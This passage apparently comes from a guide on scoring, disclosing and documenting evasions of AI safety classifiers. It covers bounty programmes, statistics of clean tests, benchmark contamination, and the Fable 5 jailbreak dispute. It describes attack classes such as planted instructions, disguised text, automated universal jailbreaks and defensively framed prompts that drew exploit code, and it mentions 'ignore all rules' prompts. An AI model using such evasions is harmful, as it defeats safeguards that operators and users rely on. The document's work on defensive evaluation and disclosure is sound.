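In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, transfers to 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output with 80 percent fidelity. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula has no term for what an attacker gains over existing tools, so a technique that extracts tutorial material from every model could score highly and still be CJS-0. A 0DIN score would help someone decide which companies to notify, but not how urgently to notify them.

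OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, is developing a broader scale, AIVSS, that covers problems such as corrupted training data. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, by a founding member of that project, warns that practitioners may end up translating between incompatible scales.

The newsletter also describes how US federal agencies set repair deadlines using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The scores didn't show whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected system, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced that approach. Jailbreak scores have the same weakness, because the same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. The developer can't judge this for every customer,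 so each operator also has to assess what the evasion could do in its product.

### Should developers score their own products?

A developer has a reason to give an evasion of its own product a low score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and that many grade reports against private criteria. Resilient Cyber expects a scale owned by developers to face the same doubts as a software company's ratings of its own flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic's proposal as a bid to set rules for the whole industry.

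Anthropic bans lowering a computed level, but a developer that wants a low level can still get one by deciding that capability gain is zero, which ends the calculation. People can also disagree in good faith about capability gain. In the dispute over Fable 5's launch, the US government treated a bypass as a national security risk, while Anthropic considered it a borderline case.

Still, leaving all the scoring to outsiders would be impractical. The developer usually receives the report first and has to set a priority at once, and it can compare the result with its unprotected model. It would be sensible for the developer to score every finding immediately and for an outside expert to rescore serious or disputed ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal of this kind. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would count these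 decisions in published statistics. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could gain work from such a system, but the proposal would show whether a developer habitually scored findings too low, whoever did the rescoring.

Publishing the four axis scores with the overall level would also help readers who think the developer has underestimated capability gain, because they could see how much that judgement affected the result.

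### The dispute over disclosure

Operators want to know about evasions early so they can add safeguards, change their settings or switch classifiers. Other developers want to check whether their own products have the same weakness, and policymakers want to know how well safeguards work. But publishing a technique before the developer has a fix also gives attackers a working method.

The problem is worse for classifiers that operators download. Microsoft can update its hosted filter for every customer at once, whereas Meta can't update a copy of Llama Guard on someone else's server. If an evasion technique becomes public, operators with old versions remain exposed until they upgrade, but if the developer keeps quiet, they may see no reason to upgrade. An entry that names the class of evasion and the version that fixes it would give them a reason without publishing the method.

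OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for evasions involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that these agreements can prevent dangerous leaks but argue that they go much too far. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even resolved ones. A participant who finds that the same technique works on another company's model may not be allowed to warn that company.

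Secrecy can also drive researchers away. Some publish their findings on social media instead, and others may decide not to look for evasions. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Software security has long used delayed disclosure as a compromise. The finder keeps the details private for a few months while the company works on a fix, but can still alert others who are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI, with agreements that always keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. The set period is important for classifiers because a fix may only be partial. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, the developer could postpone disclosure indefinitely.

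Evaluators can also publish results while withholding the attacks. Gray Swan reports break rates for each model but keeps its benchmark items private, partly so that developers can't train on them. Readers can still compare models, but they have to trust that the hidden items are sound. Letting another evaluator inspect the items in confidence would reduce the trust required.

For most evasions, the developer can safely tell operators the class of evasion, the harms involved, how reliably it works and the state of the fix as soon as it has confirmed them. The case for complete silence is strongest when an evasion has no known remedy and is so simple that naming its class would lead people to it. Even then, the developer can privately warn operators whose products put people at serious risk.

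### Where to send a report

Many people who find an evasion have nowhere suitable to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and relies on reporting buttons in its products. These buttons let users complain about a particular answer but don't let them describe the technique behind it.

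In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed what was then xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. The same fear could discourage a classifier developer from keeping evasion records, so operators have a reason to require them by contract.

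Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, share it with other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to government pressure after the Fable 5 launch rather than to the relative danger of the two subjects. They want the same terms extended to other harms.

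*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify affected developers and governments together, and publish statistics on how long each developer took to fix problems.

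The proposed clearinghouse is modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. A clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working attacks, so it would need very strong security.

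### Testing with government institutes

Governments can test safeguards in confidence, and few companies can match their expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

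The institutes had much more access than an ordinary researcher. They could test classifier prototypes before release, as well as models with no safeguards, partial safeguards or full safeguards. Anthropic also gave them its detailed content rules, information about the safeguards' design and known vulnerabilities, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to successively stronger defences.

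Testers found that Anthropic's safeguards were vulnerable to planted instructions and to several kinds of disguised text, including some universal jailbreaks. They also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic patched the weaknesses to planted instructions. It redesigned the safeguards after one universal jailbreak to protect against the whole class of evasion, because a patch would have stopped only that technique. At the time of writing, it was still using the results of the automated attacks to improve its defences.

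This access explains how the institutes could find so much, but it also makes everyday risk harder to judge from their findings, because most attackers have neither scores nor design documents. Anthropic doesn't report how long the testers took, how often each evasion worked, or how the fixes affected false alarms. It could add those figures without revealing any technique, to give operators some idea of how much effort the improved classifiers can withstand.

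## Reporting a test that found nothing

When a test finds no misses or no evasions, the developer has to report that result without implying that none exist. A reader who trusts a classifier more than its test results justify may drop other safeguards. How much a clean result shows depends on how many items the tester used and who chose them.

### What zero misses can rule out

Suppose a classifier misses a share *p* of all fraud messages, and a tester picks *n* fraud messages at random. The classifier catches any one of them with probability 1 − *p*, so it catches all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest miss rate still compatible with the test:

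upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so with 30 items or more the bound is roughly 3/*n*. The last column of this table applies it to the chat service in the earlier example, which receives 1,000 policy-breaking messages a day:

| Items tested, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate | Misses per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 |
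| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 |

Microsoft suggests starting with 50 test items per category. A filter that catches all 50 could still have a miss rate of 5.8 percent for that category. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 percent, a developer needs about 3,000 items without a miss.

A small test can also find no misses by luck. A classifier that misses 5 percent of harmful messages has about an 8 percent chance of catching all 50 in a test. If the developer tests it in ten languages with 50 harmful messages each, and its true miss rate is 5 percent in every language, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one language will show no misses. If the developer then advertises "no misses in Dutch," it is reporting a lucky result, which readers could see if it published all ten.

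The bound is one-sided, so it gives only a highest plausible value. For 50 clean items, the Wilson formula used for the earlier intervals would give 7.1 percent instead of 5.8 percent, because it splits the 5 percent risk of error between the two ends of the range. Either figure is acceptable if the developer states the method used.

Both methods assume that whoever grades the test recognises every miss. If the grader notices only half of them, the true bound is twice as high. Both methods also assume that the developer counted every item. Suppose a developer tests items one at a time, patches the classifier after each miss and restarts the count. If each patch fixes only the message that got through, the miss rate will stay at about 5 percent, but the developer will still reach 50 clean items in a row after about 240 items on average. A truthful report of "no misses in the final 50" would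 therefore be almost no evidence of a low miss rate.

### When an attacker chooses the items

The arithmetic works for random samples of ordinary harmful content. But like any measured miss rate, the bound is a poor guide to deliberate evasion, because an attacker needs only one fraud message that passes, even if few others would.

A random sample may also contain no example of a disguise that gets past the classifier. If one fraud message in 10,000 uses a particular disguise, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74 percent chance of including none. The test could then find no misses and put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.1 percent, even if the disguise works every time. Once someone posts the technique online, its share of the traffic will grow, and the miss rate will rise although nobody has changed the classifier. A clean audit of live traffic has the same limitation, because it covers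 only the messages people were sending at the time.

Developers therefore also ask skilled people to attack the classifier. These tests give much better evidence about evasion, but it isn't obvious how to measure the effort behind them. Hours are a better measure than the number of attempts, since many attempts are slight variations on one idea, though an expert may get as much done in an hour as a beginner does in weeks.

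### Public test sets and new prompts

Testers can also get a misleadingly good result by using old attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten openly available guardrail models on 1,445 English prompts, sending each prompt to each model once. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and most of the harmful ones among these were jailbreak prompts shared in 2022 and 2023. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Many of those presented a request as business or academic research, and others appealed to sympathy.

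Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 percent. It scored 91.0 percent on the public prompts and 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts in training, a problem known as contamination. Developers collect training data widely, so it can easily include a public test. The classifier may then recognise the test prompts without having learned to recognise similar ones.

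Part of the fall in accuracy simply reflects the different mix of prompts. About 38 percent of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 7 percent of the new ones, so a classifier that rarely flags anything would score much worse on the new set even if it missed the same share of harmful prompts in both. Young's totals can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates for the new prompts are ranges because the published accuracy combines the 10 harmless prompts with the 135 harmful ones.

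| Model | Accuracy: public | Accuracy: new | Harmful prompts caught: public | Harmful prompts caught: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

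Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about as few harmful prompts in one set as in the other. Qwen3Guard's fall was real. It missed about a tenth of the harmful public prompts and about two thirds of the new ones. (These calculations use the paper's stated totals. Its list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, not 1,445, which is a reason not to lean on the exact figures.)

Chance can't explain the 57-point gap in Qwen3Guard's accuracy, since Young puts the margin of error with 145 new prompts at 8.2 percentage points. A more serious alternative explanation is that the new prompts were of a different and harder kind. Young chose styles that seemed likely to work, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. A classifier that had never seen either set might also do better on an old jailbreak prompt, with its obvious instruction to ignore all rules, than on a polite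 question from someone claiming to be a supplier.

The labels may also be at fault. Young's published examples of attacks include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse, but a guardrail model built to detect violence, hate or weapons would be right to let the message through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but the standard they shared may not be the one the classifiers' developers had in mind.

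Young accepts that the study can't prove contamination. A better test would add new prompts in the same styles as the old ones, with labels based on each model's own policy. If Qwen3Guard also did badly on those, the most likely explanation would be that it was trained on the public prompts. If it did well, the kind of prompt would explain its earlier poor results. Even before anyone runs such a test, a developer should state whether its test items were public before it finished training the classifier, and add new, unpublished items.

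Two of the models also sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6 percent of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1 percent. Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational responses and checked a sample by hand. If an operator's software blocks a prompt only when it receives the word "unsafe", it would let all of these prompts through. A tester who counts only explicit "safe" labels as misses would leave these cases out and could wrongly report that the classifier had no failures.

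### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both a clean result for its Constitutional Classifiers and a less favorable one that followed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model while a prototype of the classifiers guarded it. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none succeeded.

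Anthropic couldn't practically deploy that prototype because it refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. The company built a lighter version, which still increased computing use by 23.7 percent, and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. About 4.4 percent of them, or some 440 prompts, got through, compared with 86 percent when the model had no classifiers. These individual prompts worked even though nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

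In February 2025, Anthropic opened the lighter version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another's technique borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the last answer. The other two participants' techniques didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

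Both results could have occurred even if the second version was as strong as the first. Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the public challenge. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test would have a 44 percent chance of finding none. The first result alone ruled out only rates higher than about one per 1,000 hours.

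The comparison is rough because the questions, participants and incentives all differed. It also depends heavily on which participants are counted. Counting everyone who tried the demo gives 13,960 users and more than 10,000 hours, so Anthropic could have reported one success per 10,000 hours for the same event. It chose the smaller group to see how the system performed against people with some jailbreaking experience, and published both totals.

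Anthropic points out that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated repeated blocks and patched weaknesses. But a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after seven days.

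The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and about 10 percent on one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions. Most participants submitted again. That error rate would hardly affect an average, but a single wrongly rejected submission could have changed the number of universal jailbreaks from one to zero. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

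Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 2026 successor. A probe that takes little compute screens all traffic using signals from inside the main model and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. That classifier evaluates the prompt and answer together because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless separately. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic says none of the red-teamers has "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak.

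Anthropic expresses the single vulnerability as 0.005 per thousand queries. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure doesn't estimate the chance that an attack will work, because the 198,000 attempts were not a random sample. The 1,700 hours of testing were also fewer than in 2025. If the new system were exactly as vulnerable as the one in the public challenge, a test of that length would still have about a 63 percent chance of finding no universal jailbreak.

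Other results are better evidence that the design improved. When Anthropic gave the classifier both the prompt and the answer, successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the finished system refused only 0.05 percent of harmless queries, so the extra protection did not come just from blocking more queries of every kind.

### Claude Fable 5

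The dispute over Fable 5 involved both a clean test result and a successful bypass. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or other tool that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. This is more demanding than FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, so a test could find a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition but none by Anthropic's.

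The announcement also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. According to AISI's own account, included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), AISI's testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still modifying the technique when Anthropic released the model, and warned that its results were interim and shouldn't be compared with its tests of other safeguards.

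An operator who read only about the bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would have formed a very different impression from one who also read about AISI's test. The two results don't contradict each other, because a technique that works on single questions or on parts of a task isn't universal. But an hour of one test clearly wasn't equivalent to an hour of the other. In the system card, Anthropic expected only that the classifiers would withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That sentence would have been more useful to most readers than the bounty result.

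Anthropic did choose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, a precaution every such test needs so that a tester's failure reflects the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. The bounty's result is also harder to interpret because some participants attacked Fable 5 itself, while others attacked similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the launch announcement doesn't give the share of the 1,000 hours spent on each.

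Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also argued that the technique had weakened the main model's own refusals but left the separate classifiers intact. SecurityWeek reports no independent test of either account, and screenshots of a model's answers can't show whether a classifier should have blocked them.

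*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026), from the bug bounty programme 0DIN, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, down from 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Anthropic had reported that an outside partner tried 30 public techniques with harmful cybersecurity requests and that none worked. Both results may be right, because the partner tested single requests about cyberattacks, and a technique that fails there may succeed elsewhere. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of public techniques, finding none that worked would have been compatible with 9.5 percent of all such techniques working. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks are common, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that they are rare.

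On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

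Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It repeats that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and argues that a narrow one shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model.

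In the statement, Anthropic named AISI among the testers but left out its partial success. Anthropic also wrote that nobody had shown it a "concerning" narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That claim is hard to assess against AISI's account, which describes answers to questions about offensive hacking but not how dangerous those answers were.

On 30 June, the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic could describe the evidence more fully. Amazon researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. Anthropic found that older and less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. It concluded that the technique had elicited only routine defensive work within the classifiers' safety margin.

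Willison (2026), a blogger on software and AI, quoted a similar assessment, which held that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at fixing bugs. But the exploit code is harder to dismiss as routine. Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, the classifier missed something it was meant to catch, even if an attacker gained nothing from it. Anthropic's comparison with other models is evidence about how severe the bypass was, which its draft scale rates separately.

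Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it doesn't give the number of cases. Even if the classifier blocked every attempt in a test, the test would need about 300 attempts to support a figure of 99 percent, and the result would still apply only to that technique. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, extraordinarily strong.

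| Claim | Evidence made public | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak before launch | Anthropic's totals; AISI's account of partial success | Anthropic and AISI both describe progress towards one, but no complete success |
| Pliny the Liberator got past the safeguards | Screenshots | None on whether this was a bypass |
| Eleven known jailbreaks worked on the first day | 0DIN's own count | None |
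| Amazon's technique justified suspending the model | Anthropic's description of the report; the directive gave no details | Fable 5 found vulnerabilities and wrote one exploit demonstration; Anthropic disputed the danger |
| The new classifier blocks that technique | Anthropic's figure of over 99 percent | CAISI tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them very strong |

Anthropic had warned from the start that some jailbreaks would succeed, so Amazon's finding didn't disprove Anthropic's result of "no universal jailbreak." But officials and customers couldn't tell from that result how many narrow jailbreaks to expect. If Anthropic had published the number of narrow jailbreaks the bounty had already produced, with a severity rating for each, everyone could have judged whether Amazon's was unusual.

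### Relaxing other checks

A clean result can make an operator less safe if people respond by checking less carefully, which psychologists call automation complacency. Suppose a classifier misses 50 harmful messages a day and human reviewers find 30 of them, so 20 reach users. The operator installs a better version that misses only 25, and tells the reviewers that testers found no way past it. If the reviewers then find only 5, 20 messages a day still reach users.

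An operator can measure whether reviewers catch less after hearing that a test found nothing. It can plant known policy-breaking messages among those that reviewers check, tell a randomly chosen half of the reviewers about the clean result, and compare how many planted messages each group finds. About 100 planted messages per group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 40 percent in the share found, or somewhat more if each reviewer sees many of them. The planted messages should resemble messages the classifier actually misses, since reviewers may catch obvious abuse even when they are less careful.

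A developer's precautions help show how far to rely on a clean result. Anthropic recommended using other defences alongside its Constitutional Classifiers before the public challenge. With Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention of all customer traffic to look for attacks the classifiers had missed, although it admitted that this had real drawbacks with customers. An operator who stops monitoring because Anthropic found no universal jailbreak would be relying on that result more than Anthropic does.

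### Wording a clean result

"Our testers were unable to bypass the classifier" could describe an afternoon's work by two employees or two months' work by 183 outsiders. For a random sample, the developer can fix this by giving the number of items and the bound:

> Version 3.3 missed none of 300 newly written threats in English. Its miss rate on threats like these could still be as high as 1.0 percent (one-sided 95 percent bound).

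A test by attackers needs more explanation. The developer should state how many people took part, how skilled they were, how long they spent and what reward they could expect, since unpaid volunteers may keep their best techniques for a programme that pays. It should also describe the testers' access, because their failure to evade the classifier is more reassuring if they could see its scores than if they saw only a refusal message.

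The version matters because developers often change a classifier between the test and the release, as Anthropic did in 2025. An accurate summary of its first result could have read:

> In a two-month test of a prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and none found one. The prototype refused too many harmless questions for general use, and we have not repeated the test on the version that replaced it.

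Developers rarely report why a test ended. It may have ended because the end date was fixed beforehand, the money ran out, or the product was due for release. Anthropic's bounty and AISI's test were both still running when Fable 5 launched, so their results at launch were interim. The developer should also disclose whether it patched the classifier during the test and, if so, whether it restarted the count afterwards.

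Finally, readers need to know what nobody tried and which lesser successes the headline leaves out. A complete entry for the invented classifier might be:

> From 3 to 28 August 2026, twelve outside testers spent 240 hours trying to get fraud messages past version 3.3 of the classifier (policy version 7, threshold 0.5). All had previously found evasions in other classifiers, and we paid them by the hour with a bonus for each success. They could see whether a message passed, but not its score. They found no technique that worked on more than half of our 20 test requests, though 31 individual messages got through. We set the end date in advance and did not change the classifier during the test. Nobody tried other languages, conversations of more than ten turns or automated search.

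An operator can work out from the 240 hours that testers like these might still find such a technique once every 80 hours, or two working weeks for one person. If a successful fraud would be worth more to a criminal than two weeks' work, the operator should keep reviewing payment requests by hand.

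## Writing the limitation statement for an operator's decisions

An operator must decide whether to adopt a classifier, which threshold to set and what other safeguards to add. The information needed for those decisions is often spread across several documents, as with Llama Guard 4's model card and usage guide. A limitation statement brings together the classifier's scope, error rates, recorded evasions and gaps in testing, in the order an operator needs them. One page is usually enough, with the full test results attached.

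### How people read model documentation

Many people who build AI models into products don't seem to start with the documentation. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 such developers and surveyed another 86 for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025). Of the 16 interviewed, 5 described studying a model's published information for risks, while 14 described testing for failures. One said that a lot of people choose Meta's models and that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

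The survey respondents nevertheless rated poor documentation as one of their two biggest obstacles, tied with a shortage of staff. Perhaps developers skip documentation because it has rarely helped them. If they first open a limitation statement while testing, it should at least list what to test.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) studied whether a better format changes what readers do. Their software writes a report that ranks a model's risks, ties them to particular uses and lists remedies. In a first study, 50 developers had to ask a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants, and 74 percent of them preferred the new report to the risk section of an ordinary model card. On a five-point scale for clear remedies, they rated the new report 4.08 and the model card section 3.08.

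In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models. They then read about a real incident, read a risk report on each model, and could change their choice. Everyone did this once with ordinary cards and once with the new reports. Three of the researchers scored the answers and found that developers and designers gave better reasons for their choices after reading the new reports. Media professionals improved too, but chance could explain their improvement. Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report.

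Rao and colleagues link the lower confidence to more careful thinking, and report that it fell further with their own format. But the difference between the formats was small enough to be chance, and reading about the incident could have unsettled people whatever the report contained. Eighty-two percent of developers switched models after reading the new reports, compared with 76 percent after ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. The researchers had paired models of similar quality, so the study can't show whether switching was better. It does support ranking limits and giving a remedy for each, but because the researchers paid participants to read the page, it can't show that a busy operator would read it.

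A developer can learn more about its own readers by showing a draft to a few customers. The interview guide in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, has good questions for this about what readers are trying to decide, what information they would need, and what is typically missing.

### What to include and in what order

The most serious limitations should come first, since some readers will stop there. A developer should rank them by how much harm a miss does, how often it happens, and whether an operator would notice it without help. A failure to check any streamed answers should usually rank above a failure to catch 8 percent of fraud, because the operator's log may not show that the streamed answers went unchecked.

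Rao and colleagues rank a risk higher if it affects more uses or has already caused harm in a recorded incident. This is a sensible start, but it would rank a newly discovered failure too low. The developer also can't rank limitations for every customer, so it should state in each top entry which operators are affected, such as "services where users can send money".

Scope comes next, because English error rates don't help an operator whose users write in Polish. The statement then gives miss rates by category at two or more thresholds, with intervals and the matching false alarm rates. Evasion records need a separate section because an attacker can repeat a successful evasion at will. The statement should end with a list of what nobody tested, so that readers can distinguish a language in which the classifier did well from one the developer never tried.

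For each limitation, the developer should tell operators when it occurs, what goes wrong, what the evidence is, and what they can do about it. Suppose a developer has written that "performance may degrade in longer conversations". It could instead write that in conversations of more than ten turns, the classifier ignores earlier turns and can miss a threat that depends on them. Operators could then check whether their products are affected. The developer should also state whether it tested for the problem, for example on 100 long conversations, or inferred it from the classifier's design. Finally, it should suggest a response, such as having moderators read the whole conversation when a user complains.

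*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that much of the advice developers give to people building on their models was too generic to act on. The most common recommendation, at about 30 percent, was to assess the risks of one's own use. Stability AI, for instance, told users of its Beluga model to perform safety testing suited to their applications. Microsoft's suggestion to use a blocklist for missed content is better because an operator can carry it out the same day. It would be better still if Microsoft also estimated how many misses the blocklist prevents and how many false alarms it adds.

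### Published proposals and a real example

Chae and colleagues, whose survey found many vague warnings in model cards, propose a "safety card" for open-weight models, with sections numbered 0 to 8. In section 4, the developer records how the model responded to direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play and gradual escalation, along with the size of the test set and who or what graded the answers. Section 6 has space for specific failure modes and anything the developer didn't evaluate, plus a checklist of unknowns, such as safety behaviour across languages. A classifier developer could adopt section 6 almost unchanged.

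The order suits an operator less well, because the limitations come after sections on the model's identity, ancestry, training and behaviour. Section 5, on quantitative evidence, is optional, so a developer could tick "resists role-play jailbreaks" without reporting whether the model resisted 60 percent of them or 99 percent. Chae and colleagues designed the card for general models, so it has no field for a threshold or a false alarm rate. It does have a field for a bypass method, though naming only the class of evasion would be safer.

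The card lists ancestry before benchmarks because a model trained on another model's output may inherit its behavior, and operators often can't find out which model that was. An operator choosing a single classifier will usually care more about error rates. Ancestry becomes more useful when combining two classifiers, since related models may miss the same content. The card isn't meant for hosted services such as Microsoft's, although their customers have no access to the model and depend even more on what the developer discloses.

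AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) has five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, and gathers evidence, partly through third parties. It then plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A limitation statement should include the information from the first step. If a developer built a classifier to stop casual abuse, its customers should know that before they rely on it against organised criminals.

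AISI's process ends with the developer arguing that its own safeguards are adequate. An operator has to judge whether they are adequate in a product the developer may never have seen, so the operator needs the underlying error rates as well as the developer's conclusion.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to meeting that need. It recommends reporting results by category of biological risk, with false alarm rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate reports for each major way of deploying a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. The report hasn't been formally peer reviewed and covers only biology, but these recommendations would work for any safety classifier.

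Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company has sufficient safeguards against its model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its summary acknowledges weaker protection against threats that need only a little help from the model, and against routes to such weapons that Anthropic hadn't focused on. These limitations appear near the end of the summary, after the case for the safeguards, but a limitation statement would put them first because they are what a reader needs to know.

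The same report warns that the deployed classifiers might be easier to get past than those in the public challenge of February 2025, because they were smaller and Anthropic aimed for fewer false alarms. It also estimates that the four people who answered all eight questions in that challenge needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. These figures leave out everyone who tried and failed, so they understate the effort a typical attacker would need.

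### Choosing a threshold

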